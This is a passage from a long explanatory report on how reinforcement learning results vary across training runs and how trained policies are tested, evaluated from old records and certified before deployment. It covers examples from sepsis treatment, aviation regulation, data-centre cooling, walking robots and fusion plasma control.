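So in 59% of such experiments, the fragile algorithm would score 100 in every run and look reliable. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) reports results from 50 seeds for each variant of its algorithm, with a 95% interval for the probability that a new seed would succeed. When all 50 runs succeeded, the interval was 92.9% to 100%. With five successes out of five, the same formula gives 57% to 100%.

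Agarwal and colleagues also propose the *performance profile*, a graph that keeps failures visible by showing the share of runs that score above each level. For the fragile algorithm, the share would stay at 90% as the level rises from 0 to 100.

### Reliability during and after training

Chan and colleagues measure spread by the *interquartile range*, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. They measure worst cases by CVaR, which here is the average of the lowest returns.

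| What varies | Spread | Worst cases |
|---|---|---|
| Performance within one training run | Range of the changes between successive tests | Average of the sharpest drops between tests, and of the deepest falls below an earlier peak |
| Performance across training runs | Range across runs | Average of the worst runs |
| Episodes of one trained policy | Range across episodes | Average of the worst episodes |

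The fragile algorithm shows why both columns matter. Its interquartile range across runs is zero because at least three quarters of the runs score exactly 100. Its CVaR at the 10% level is also zero, but here zero is the worst possible result, meaning the worst tenth of runs earn nothing.

Chan and colleagues applied these measures to five algorithms on simulated robots, with 30 runs per task. Two actor-critic methods, SAC and TD3, had the best median performance. SAC was more reliable than TD3 during training on every measure, but after training, both ranked relatively poorly for reliability from episode to episode. On 60 Atari games, Rainbow had higher median performance than IQN, but IQN was more reliable on many of the measures. Each Atari game had only five runs per algorithm, too few to learn much about the worst runs. All these results are rankings, so they don't show how large the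 differences were.

Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, looked more closely at single trained policies. They trained three algorithms on five Atari games with ten seeds each, then had every trained policy play 100 games. For PPO on Breakout, scores covered nearly the whole range possible in the first level. The mean was 209.3, with a standard error of 3.2. The standard error measures uncertainty about the mean, not how much the scores vary. If it was calculated from all 1,000 games, the standard deviation was about 100 points.

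One algorithm's scores on the game Q\*bert had two peaks. The mean score, 2,425, fell between the peaks and was among the scores its policies got least often. In another case, all ten seeds had similar score distributions, so nearly all the variation was between episodes. Clary and colleagues note that playing more games with a finished policy takes much less computation than training another one, so there is little excuse for not reporting the score distribution.

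### Settings chosen before training

*Hyperparameters*, such as the sizes of the network and the learning steps, are chosen before a run starts. A bad choice can matter more than an unlucky seed. When Henderson and colleagues gave PPO a larger policy network on the half-cheetah, its average return fell from 2,201 to −1,180.

The number of these choices has grown. DQN has 16 hyperparameters and its successor Rainbow has 25, by the count of Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*. They define an algorithm's sensitivity as the difference between two averages over a set of tasks:

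sensitivity = (average score with the best settings for each task) − (best average score of any single setting)

Suppose one setting scores 1.0 on walking and 0.2 on swimming, a second scores 0.3 and 0.9, and a third scores 0.7 on both. Tuning for each task separately gives an average of 0.95. The best single setting, the third, averages 0.7, so the sensitivity is 0.25.

Adkins and colleagues tested several ways of rescaling quantities inside PPO, some of which other researchers had proposed to make tuning easier. The variants that raised PPO's tuned score also made it more sensitive to its hyperparameters. Part of an algorithm's apparent improvement may therefore come from relying more on tuning.

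Unequal tuning can also change which algorithm earns the most reward. In the simulator built by Tomilin and colleagues, three constrained methods earned rewards between 25 and 34 on a task where a robot pushes a block. One PPO setting limits how far each update can change the policy. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised all three rewards to about 81, and the three methods overtook the one that had been ahead. Most of the constrained methods kept their safety costs near the limit across most settings, so tuning affected reward much more than safety.

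*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of how much performance varies between hyperparameter settings and between random seeds. Omi and colleagues trained 162,864 policies on fixed datasets, using nearly a million GPU hours. In 92% of the 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, performance varied more between settings than between seeds. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal. Running more seeds can't make up for a poor search of the settings, and Omi and colleagues suggest trying 25 to 50 settings. Seeds may matter more in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent collects its own data, which the study didn't cover.

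The choice of tasks also affects which algorithm performs best. In roughly 20–25% of random selections of 10 to 15 datasets, about as many as earlier studies used, the best algorithm was different from the best on the full set of 57 control datasets.

### Tuning on a real machine

In simulation, a search like this requires only computing time. Adkins and colleagues made 4.3 million runs, totaling 13 trillion steps. Their runs on PPO's 625 basic settings lasted 3 million steps each. A robot that takes ten steps a second would need three and a half days for one such run and six years to try every setting once. The chiller plant, which takes one step every five minutes, would need 28 years for a single run.

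Conditions would also vary in the meantime. A robot's parts wear and the weather changes, so a setting tested in March and another tested in July are not tested on the same task.

Each trial can also do harm. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four constrained methods while a simulated humanoid learned to walk within a speed limit. All four met the cost limit at the end, but three had exceeded it during training. Trying 25 settings on a real robot would mean repeating that training period 25 times, and a badly chosen setting could make the violations worse.

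An engineer can tune hyperparameters in a simulator, but the settings that work best there may not suit the real system. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows how a few easy tasks can give false confidence. DQN worked about equally well over a wide range of settings on three classic control tasks, but it was sensitive to them on a fourth, landing a simulated spacecraft.

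Learning from recorded data removes the need for exploration, but the finished policies still need testing. Omi and colleagues scored each one over 100 simulated episodes. Testing 25 settings this way on a robot arm, at one minute per attempt, would take about 42 hours, plus the time someone spends putting the parts back.

### Measurements from 2026, and whether reporting has improved

Faster simulators have made it practical to do more runs. Tomilin and colleagues ran all their experiments on one graphics processor in two weeks, and estimate that the same work would have taken almost a year with the most widely used older benchmark. They trained eight algorithms on eight tasks with 20 seeds each, then calculated how wide the 95% interval would have been with fewer seeds. On average, the interval extended about 90% of the mean to either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five.

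Seeds beyond five narrowed the interval only slowly. With ten seeds, the interval was about 5% on the easiest tasks and still about 30% on the hardest, where a run occasionally failed to learn anything useful. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results. A narrow interval from three runs is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm is consistent.

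*GzDRL*, from September 2026, reports a drone test in which five runs that differed only in their random seeds had an average return of 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27. Five runs are too few to estimate the standard deviation precisely. If returns are roughly bell-shaped, the true value could be anywhere between 0.8 and 3.6. If it is 1.27, then by the rule of thumb, confirming a 5% improvement would require about 32 runs of each version.

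Reporting practice has improved, at least where runs take little compute. Ray and colleagues used three seeds per task for Safety Gym in 2019. In 2026, Tomilin and colleagues used ten for their main results, and Tanaka and Mahmood used 100. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* uses the same 50 seeds for every variant and reports bootstrap intervals. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) builds on the reliability measures of Chan and colleagues, including those for a finished policy's worst cases.

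Studies still use few runs when each run is expensive. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained a language-model agent with 35 billion parameters using three seeds, and its success rates were 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8%. All three runs started from the same partly trained model, so they show only the variation from the reinforcement learning stage. Three seeds were enough for the paper's main comparison, in which a new method led by 20.8 points on familiar kinds of task, but would not be enough to establish a one-point lead or rule out a failure that occurs in one run in ten.

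Publishing the result of every run would let readers check the variation themselves. Agarwal and colleagues asked for this in 2021 and released all of their own runs. Omi and colleagues have released every policy they trained, with its score and settings, so readers can look up the worst runs.

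## How can a trained policy be shown to be safe enough to deploy?

A building needs only one controller, so if an algorithm sometimes produces a good policy and sometimes a bad one, an engineer can train many, test them all and install the best. The failed runs waste computing time but harm nobody. Microsoft Research's *Reliability in Reinforcement Learning* recommends a version of this for algorithms whose results differ between seeds. Its method keeps a portfolio of learning algorithms and, before each episode, picks one to act based on how well each has done so far. On the Atari game Q\*bert, a portfolio of several DQN designs ended with a better score than any single design.

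Repeated training runs are likely to produce at least one that succeeds. If one run in ten fails, the chance that five all fail is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Even if nine in ten failed, 22 runs would give a 90% chance of at least one success.

### When keeping the best run works

Training several times and keeping the best policy works when a simulator can test policies quickly, the results carry over to the real system, and the chosen policy stops learning after deployment. Unlike games, many real systems don't meet all these conditions.

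Without a faithful simulator, testing a policy can itself do harm. Comparing 20 policies on a real robot means running all 20, and if one in ten behaves unsafely, about two will do so during the comparison.

The policy that does best in a short test may also just be lucky. Suppose 20 policies each fail in 3% of episodes, and the engineer tests each one for 100 episodes. Any single policy has a 4.8% chance of having no failures, but the chance that at least one of the 20 has none is 62%. The engineer would then install a policy with a perfect record that is no better than the rest. Testing that policy for another 100 episodes would produce at least one failure about 95% of the time.

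More testing doesn't help if the test conditions are too narrow. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe training procedures that can produce many models with equally good test results but very different behaviour in use. Their models only make predictions, but policies have the same problem. Rahn and colleagues found that simulated robots with similar average returns differed greatly in how well they withstood one further update. Two delivery robots may score the same on dry floors but differ on wet ones, so testing them only on dry floors can't show which one to keep. Engineers can add wet floors to the test only if they anticipate that condition.

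If a policy keeps learning after it is selected, the tests used to select it may no longer apply. Luo and colleagues retrained their chiller controller every day, so any policy they had picked and tested would have been out of date a day later.

### How many episodes without a failure are enough?

Suppose the chosen policy goes through N test episodes without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ᴺ. The tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would make it less than 5% likely. The borderline case is

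(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, which gives N ≈ ln 20 / p ≈ 3/p

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 episode in 100,000 fails, the tester needs about 300,000 episodes without a failure, by what statisticians call the *rule of three*. At one minute per episode, a robot would have to run nonstop for 208 days. A robot with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 would fail once every 69 days on average, so the test has to last about three times the average gap between failures.

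A test that tolerates a failure has to be longer still:

| Failures the test allows | Episodes needed | Days at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 208 |
| 1 | 474,000 | 329 |
| 2 | 630,000 | 437 |

Testing several candidates also increases the number of episodes needed per policy. To allow for 20 policies, the tester can require 99.75% confidence for each, which takes about 6/p episodes instead of 3/p.

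The numbers are much larger for cars. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical company that considers the harm of one at-fault accident greater than the benefit of 100 million miles driven without one. Its cars must therefore average less than one such accident per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take 300 million miles without an at-fault accident.

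The calculation assumes that test episodes are independent and resemble those in deployment. Twenty robots could finish the 208-day test in about ten days, but they would all be tested in the same season and with little wear.

The result also applies to only one policy, so if the engineer retrains with a different seed, the count starts again. A program that retrained every day would replace its policy about 200 times before the test ended.

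### Searching for failures

A tester who can choose the starting conditions doesn't have to wait for failures to happen by chance. Uesato and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling, starting from a different posture in each episode. Of five trained agents, the median one fell about once in 110,000 episodes after training for fewer than 300,000. A tester using random postures would need more episodes than the agent trained for to have a 95% chance of seeing one fall.

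Their method trains a second network to predict how likely the agent is to fail from a given starting condition. Because the finished agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples, the network learns from records of earlier stages of training, when the agent failed more often. The method then draws many starting conditions at random, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails.

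Uesato and colleagues compared the search with random testing on the humanoid and on a simulated car, where hitting a wall counted as a failure.

| To find one failure (median agent) | Random testing | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Car, episodes | 1,000 | 5 |
| Car, time | 2.7 hours | 1.1 minutes |
| Humanoid, episodes | 110,000 | 33 |
| Humanoid, time | 77 hours | 6 minutes |

In the median case, the search needed 198 times fewer episodes for the car and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. Including the time to train the predictor, it was 27 times faster for the car and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

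They also tried replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. This found a failure after about 10,000 episodes for the median humanoid. But one humanoid had learned to handle all of those conditions, so replaying them found no failures, even though it still failed from other starting conditions.

Finding a failure does not reveal how often failures occur. To estimate the rate, the tester has to correct for having chosen difficult conditions. Suppose one starting posture in 1,000 is awkward, and the humanoid falls from 1% of awkward postures and never from any other. Its overall failure rate is then 1 in 100,000. If the tester uses only awkward postures, the humanoid falls about once in 100 episodes, and dividing by 1,000 gives the overall rate. More generally, each test result gets the weight

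w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

where p(x) is the probability of starting condition x in ordinary use and q(x) is its probability in the test. With this correction, Uesato and colleagues could estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, from 15,000 episodes. Random testing needed 510,000. At one minute each, that is the difference between ten days and almost a year.

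More efficient testing also makes it easier to choose among policies. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid, saved at different points in training. Under random testing, 36 of them had not failed by the end, so the tester could only pick among those at random. The weighted method quickly found failures in the weaker versions and selected a policy more than three times as robust.

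None of this proves that a policy is safe. The search relies on the finished agent failing in ways related to the failures of its weaker versions, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it will not be enough if the failures are entirely new. If the predictor underrates some dangerous conditions, the tester will rarely try them, and the estimated failure rate will usually be too low. Running random tests alongside the search protects against a poor predictor and takes no more than twice as much testing as random tests alone. The search is also limited to the starting conditions that the simulator can produce. By contrast, a shield like that of Alshiekh and colleagues comes with a proof that covers every case its model allows, though a real system may not fit the model.

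### Judging a policy from old records

Doctors can't test a possibly unsafe dose on hundreds of patients to see how often it does harm, and they may not have a simulator they trust. *Off-policy evaluation* uses records of decisions made under an old policy to estimate how a new one would perform, without having to run the new policy.

The basic method, importance sampling, gives more weight to recorded episodes that the new policy would have been likely to produce. If the old policy is b and the new one is π, the weight of an episode is

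w = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ)

The symbol ∏ means multiplying the ratios for all the steps. The estimated value of the new policy is the average of w·G over the records, where G is the return of each episode. This estimate is correct on average if the old policy had some chance of taking every action that the new one might take. The evaluator also has to know the old policy's action probabilities. When the old policy is the decisions of a hospital's doctors, researchers have to estimate these probabilities.

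The difficulty is the variance. Suppose each step offers two actions. The old policy chose each with probability 0.5, while the new policy chooses one of them with probability 0.9. Each recorded step multiplies the weight by 1.8 or by 0.2, with equal probability. The average factor is 1, as it should be, but the average of its square is

0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64

This average squared weight, or second moment, grows by a factor of 1.64 with every step. After 50 steps it is 1.64⁵⁰ ≈ 5.5 × 10¹⁰. The weights then have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 235,000.

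In a typical record, the old policy chose the new policy's preferred action in half the steps, so the weight is about 8 × 10⁻¹². The new policy would choose that action in about 45 of the 50 steps, but only about two records in a billion contain it that often. A database of a few thousand episodes would almost certainly contain no such record. If returns are positive, the estimate would usually be far too low.

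A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. This keeps the estimate within the range of observed returns and usually reduces the variance, but it introduces a bias that shrinks as the number of records grows. If one patient's record has nearly all the weight, the estimate will be close to that patient's outcome.

Another approach is to change the old policy only where the records support the change. Microsoft Research describes an algorithm called SPIBB that does this. In a small grid world, ordinary reinforcement learning improved on the old policy on average but was unreliable in its worst 1% of runs. SPIBB was much more reliable, but it can't find improvements that require actions the old policy rarely took.

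### The sepsis policy

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but the best doses are uncertain. In 2018 Komorowski, Celi and colleagues published the AI Clinician in *Nature Medicine*. This policy, trained by reinforcement learning on hospital records, recommends doses of both treatments.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes the system, which was trained on data from 17,083 intensive-care patients in Boston. The system divided each patient's data into four-hour blocks, assigned the patient to one of 750 states in each block, and suggested a dose of each treatment. The reward was based on whether the patient survived for 90 days.

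In the validation records, mortality was lower when doctors' doses matched the program's suggestions. But patients weren't randomly assigned to matching or different doses, so those with matching doses may have been less ill to begin with. The comparison therefore can't support the conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* that such systems far exceed the lifetime experience of human clinicians in improving outcomes.

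*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) replies to a 2019 critique by Jeter and colleagues. One dispute concerned a policy of never giving intravenous fluids or vasopressors, which usually scored higher than the doctors under weighted importance sampling. Komorowski and colleagues explain that the method discards the data of patients who received either treatment, so the policy is evaluated on only the healthiest patients. They argue that the AI Clinician didn't benefit from the same bias, because it recommends more vasopressor on average than the doctors gave.

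Their explanation accounts for the no-drug policy's high score, but it also shows that the method can rank an obviously dangerous policy above the doctors. The AI Clinician's higher doses rule out the extreme form of this bias but not milder ones. Its score still depends mainly on patients whose doctors happened to choose the treatments it recommends, and those patients may have been easier to treat in ways that the 750 states don't capture.

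There may also be very few patients whose treatment matched the policy throughout. The average record lasted about 14 blocks. If doctors chose the recommended doses half the time, independently in each block, only about one record in 16,000 would match throughout. Komorowski and colleagues report that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. In the other 237, the evidence for the recommendation came from at most 5% of cases.

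Komorowski and colleagues also tested their model of how patients' conditions change by simulating 2.5 million patient histories. The simulated death rate was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the records. But the simulated patients received the doctors' treatment, so the agreement is weak evidence about what would happen under a different policy. The reply acknowledges that off-policy evaluation is very difficult, that all the evidence was retrospective, and that the system was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients.

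The reply also admits that four-hour blocks are coarse. Sun and Tang (2026) compared block lengths in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* and got the best overall performance and stability with one- or two-hour blocks.

Fixed time blocks can also hide problems from the evaluation. Two closely related papers, *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) and *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, tested this in a grid world and a diabetes simulator. Policies trained on data forced into regular intervals performed significantly worse when they acted in the live simulation. Standard off-policy evaluation could miss the drop because the test records had been processed in the same way as the training data. The second paper warns that such results could lead researchers to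 start a clinical trial too early.

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defines four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment and uses them to assess the AI Clinician's safety. Checking recommendations against a list of hazards doesn't require an estimate of what would have happened to each patient, but it covers only the hazards on the list.

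Later studies showed the recommendations to doctors without letting the program give any treatment. According to a trial record reproduced by Syfrah, off-duty doctors in the first study, XP1, reviewed recommendations for batches of patient data. The plan for the second study, XP2, was to run the program in real time at the bedside in four British intensive care units. MedPath lists the questions for the doctors, including whether the suggested dose is too high or too low, and whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give it automatically.

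The registry entry *AI Clinician XP2* describes an observational study with a target of 64 participants, due to finish in June 2023. The study could measure whether doctors agreed with the program, but not whether its advice saved lives. The entry was last updated in February 2023, and the study's status is unknown.

A more recent policy for septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, is supported by the same kind of evidence as the original AI Clinician. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that patients whose care matched the policy's advice had lower mortality. The validation data covered nearly 11,000 patients, but a larger database does not rule out that the matching patients were healthier to begin with.

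### What aviation authorities accept

Aviation regulators have to decide what evidence is enough before passengers depend on a system. In 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. The roadmap distinguishes between *learned* AI, which stays fixed in service, and *learning* AI, which continues to change. A policy trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen is learned AI under this definition.

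The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned systems. They require a designer to show that equipment performs its intended function and that the risk from any failure is acceptably low. This is hard to show for a neural network because engineers can't trace its thousands of numerical weights back to requirements, as they can with each part of an ordinary software design. The FAA suggests extensive stress testing of the learned component, followed by further tests of the system and the whole aircraft.

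This approach lets a designer train many networks and keep the best one, because the regulator assesses the particular network that will fly. The designer can also use data collected in service to train a better network, but every new version needs its own safety assurance. The FAA notes that this limits how often designers can release updates.

A system that keeps learning during operation changes, so nobody can assess each version in advance. The safety case therefore has to cover the learning process itself, including the different policies it might produce from run to run. The FAA regards such systems as a research topic and suggests that they may need new regulations, such as requirements for continuous monitoring or repeated certification.

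The FAA wants to gain experience with learned systems in lower-risk uses first, such as small drones and experimental aircraft. It is working with companies on individual projects and has not set one standard of evidence for all of them. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts on 28 September 2026.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is further along in writing general rules. Its first proposed AI rules, published in November 2025, covered supervised and unsupervised learning and left reinforcement learning for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that added reinforcement learning and advanced automation in which the human user may be remote or absent.

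In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says the designer must show that a system works safely and reliably within a declared range of operating conditions. The evidence it expects includes robustness tests, performance monitoring and *configuration control*, which means tracking exactly which version is in use. The paper doesn't use the FAA's terms "learned" and "learning", but configuration control would be very difficult for a system that changed its own policy in flight.

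Neither agency has finished its rules for reinforcement learning. Comments on EASA's 2025 proposal closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), are also writing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft. In August 2025, they planned to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

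## How have physical systems come to use deep reinforcement learning all the same?

Aviation regulators are still writing their rules, but engineers have already used deep reinforcement learning to run cooling plants, hold fusion plasmas in shape and train robots. They did this largely by moving the trial and error into a simulator, learning from old records, or letting a machine practise on the job within narrow limits and with people nearby.

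These projects differ in where the trial and error happened, who or what enforced the limits, how the engineers handled differences between training runs, and whether the policy kept learning in use.

### Learning on a working plant

Luo and colleagues' chiller program did its trial and error on the plant itself. It explored on 5% of its steps, or about 14 times in a full day of control. Exploratory actions had to pass the same checks as all other actions.

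The 59 limits on actions were easy to enforce, because the program never proposed an action outside them. The 24 limits on later sensor readings depended on prediction. Ten networks predicted each reading, and the program discarded an action if

μ + σ > u

where μ is the average prediction, σ the disagreement between the networks and u the limit. Suppose the water must stay below 45 °F (about 7 °C). If the networks predict 44.5 °F on average and disagree by 0.7, the sum is 45.2 and the program discards the action.

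The predictions were sometimes wrong, and the program broke its sensor limits about as often as the old controller did. Some limits were too tight for either of them to meet. The building managers had never had to write their limits down so precisely, and certain combinations left no permitted action. When that happened, or when a reading went too far past its limit, the old controller automatically took over. An operator then had to flip a switch before the program could resume. The building's own software also checked every command and could change it.

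Luo and colleagues used a fixed rule instead of the program for one decision, the number of chillers to run. They did so because a chiller may not switch on and off more than once every two hours, while the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

Using ten networks gave some protection against a bad result from the daily retraining. The researchers also built tests from a few dozen known facts about the plant, such as that running too many chillers when demand is low wastes energy. They came to rely mainly on a new model's score on these tests when deciding whether to install it. They do not report how much the policies differed from day to day.

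Luo and colleagues developed their algorithm from one that Google used in its own data centres. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, list eight safeguards for Google's system, including a second check by the local controls and an override for the operators. They report that the system's improvement over past performance grew from 12% to around 30% in nine months. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it could have been ordinary predictive control. However, Luo and colleagues describe their core reinforcement learning algorithm as similar to Google's, which is some evidence that Google's system also used reinforcement learning.

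### Learning from old records alone

*Offline reinforcement learning* trains a policy entirely on records of another controller's operation, so the training can't harm the machine. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes one such system, DeepThermal, which learned from the past operating data of thermal power stations to control their combustion.

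The method handles actions poorly when the records don't contain them. Suppose a fan always ran at between 60% and 80% of full speed, and the network has to score ten speeds outside that range. Each would earn −100, but the network's estimates are typically off by about 10 points in either direction. On average, the speed with the highest estimate will look about 15 points better than it is, because choosing the highest estimate tends to select a large overestimate. A program that explored would try this speed and discover the error, but an offline program can't. If the offline program bootstraps, the inflated estimate also spreads to earlier states.

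The usual defence is to keep the policy close to the recorded actions. A common version looks for the policy π that maximises the average over the records of

λQ(s, π(s)) − ‖π(s) − a‖²

where a is the recorded action. With a small λ, the policy copies the old controller and gains little. With a large λ, it relies on value estimates that may be wrong.

In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a model of a server room to predict changes both forwards and backwards in time. They added a third term that penalised actions for which the two predictions disagreed. They also encoded in the network which sensors were near which cooling units, so it had less to learn from the data.

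Zhan and colleagues tested the policy in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. At first the operator let it control only 4 of the 11 cooling units in a room, then 6, and finally all of them. In more than 2,000 hours of operation during 2024, they observed no violation of the temperature or operating limits. They report energy savings of 14–21%.

That percentage compares the energy used by the air-cooling units with the energy used by the servers, and leaves out the chillers that supply the cold water. The policy tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly wider, which can raise energy use on the water side. The result is therefore not comparable with the 9% and 13% that Luo and colleagues measured for whole chiller plants. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) makes the same criticism of reported savings in general, and warns that they may be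 a poor guide to what another operator could achieve. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from working installations has lagged behind the development of algorithms.

A data centre wouldn't let anyone try out methods that might overheat its servers, so Zhan and colleagues built a small test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit. They ran each method for six hours at three levels of load. Conservative Q-learning, a standard offline method, let the air exceed the 22 °C limit, even though it deliberately lowers its value estimates for actions missing from the recorded data. The new method kept the air within the limit throughout.

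Luo and colleagues had much less success with old records. They had about ten times as much data from the old controller as from their own program, but got better models by leaving the old controller's data out, because that controller had hardly varied its actions. Whether records are enough probably depends on how varied they are and how much physics the designer can build in. Zhan and colleagues also say little about run-to-run variation, and their main results compare methods without showing how much the policy would change with another seed.

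### Training in a simulator

Meta has cooled data centres with a policy trained in a physics simulator. Its paper *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) explains that the company ruled out learning on the live system because mistakes could breach service requirements or overheat equipment. The program started from real past conditions, tried different settings in the simulator and learned from the ones that worked best. The trained policy set the airflow in one pilot region, where it cut fan energy by 20% and water use by 4% on average. Meta reports that temperatures stayed within specification, but gives no figures for separate training runs.

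The sim-to-real gap has two main causes. Some of the simulator's numbers may be wrong, such as the mass of an arm or the friction of a floor. The simulator may also leave something out, such as play in a gearbox.

One wrong number in a simulator can cause a crash in the real world. Suppose a cart learns in a simulator where its brakes slow it by 1 m/s every second. It learns to drive at 2 m/s when it is 2 metres from a wall, which is just slow enough to stop. If the real brakes slow it by only 0.8 m/s every second, it needs 2.5 metres to stop and hits the wall at about 0.9 m/s.

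*Domain randomisation* trains the policy in many versions of the simulator at once. Let ξ stand for the uncertain numbers. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws ξ from a range P, and training maximises the average return over the whole range:

E over ξ from P [ J(π; ξ) ]

If the braking strength varies uniformly between 0.5 and 1.5, a cart that must be able to stop at any strength in that range has to keep to 1.4 m/s, the same limit a safety filter would set. A policy with memory can do better because it can estimate the braking strength from how the cart has responded so far.

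Because the formula maximises an average, the cart may instead learn to drive at 1.6 m/s and crash in the 14% of versions with the weakest brakes, if the penalty for crashing is small compared with the reward for speed. And if the real brakes reach only 0.4, the cart will not have trained with brakes that weak.

Walking robots are the best-known success of training in simulation. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how the company trained one network on thousands of simulated humanoids at once, producing years of simulated experience in a few hours. Each humanoid had different physical properties, and they crossed varied terrain, where they tripped, slipped and were shoved. The company also gave the policy extra reward for copying recordings of human walking, which produced a natural gait.

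Figure then ran the network on real robots without further training. A controller in the robot corrected the force at each joint about a thousand times a second to compensate for errors in the simulated motors. Ten robots walked with the same network and no individual adjustment. The company does not say how often they fell or how many training runs it took to get the network.

Engineers can also make the simulator more accurate. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) measured how the real joints of the four-legged robot ANYmal responded to commands and trained a second network to imitate that response. This network then represented the motors in the simulator.

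Training in simulation also works for some robotic manipulation tasks. *Generalizable Robotic Insertion with World Models* (2026) reports that, in several earlier projects, policies trained in simulation to fit parts together performed only slightly worse on real robots. In at least one of these projects, the real equipment closely matched the simulated set-up.

### Controlling a fusion plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber that uses magnetic fields to hold a very hot plasma away from its walls. In *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained policies in a simulator and then ran them unchanged on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. The policies sent commands to 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. They held the plasma in several shapes, and in one experiment kept two plasmas in the chamber at once.

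During training, the researchers varied the plasma's properties within ranges known from past experiments. They also used penalties and ended episodes early to keep the policy away from conditions that were dangerous or that the simulator modelled badly. On the real machine, an ordinary controller started each plasma before handing over to the policy.

A fusion experiment on TCV lasts only a few seconds, and the machine can survive losing its plasma. In a full-size reactor, a sudden loss could damage the walls, so success on TCV does not show that the same risk would be acceptable there.

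In *Avoiding Fusion Plasma Tearing Instability with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to avoid tearing instabilities, which break up the magnetic field that confines the plasma and can end the experiment. They first trained a model on past experiments at DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, to predict the risk of an instability. They then used this model to train the policy to keep the plasma's pressure high and the predicted risk below a threshold. On the real machine, the policy did this by adjusting the heating beams and the shape of the plasma. Because the threshold applies to predicted risk, the reliability of the safety limit depends on the model's accuracy.

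Work on TCV has since focused on accuracy and training time. *Towards Practical Reinforcement Learning for Tokamak Magnetic Control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) reports up to 65% better shape accuracy in simulation and training for new tasks at least three times as fast. In October 2025, Google DeepMind and Commonwealth Fusion Systems announced that they would work together on control methods for SPARC, a larger tokamak then under construction.

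### Robots that learn from human corrections

Some robots learn by trial and error on real hardware, usually with a person beside them. Jianlan Luo and three colleagues presented one such method, HIL-SERL, in the 2024 paper *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. Training starts from a small number of demonstrations. The robot then practises while a person watches. If it is about to fail, the person takes over and steers it back.

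A person's correction in HIL-SERL stops a bad action and also shows the robot a good one in the kind of situation it handles badly, whereas the overseer in the Atari experiments of Saunders and colleagues only blocked bad actions. HIL-SERL stores these corrections alongside the robot's own attempts and learns from both. The person has to step in less often as the policy improves.

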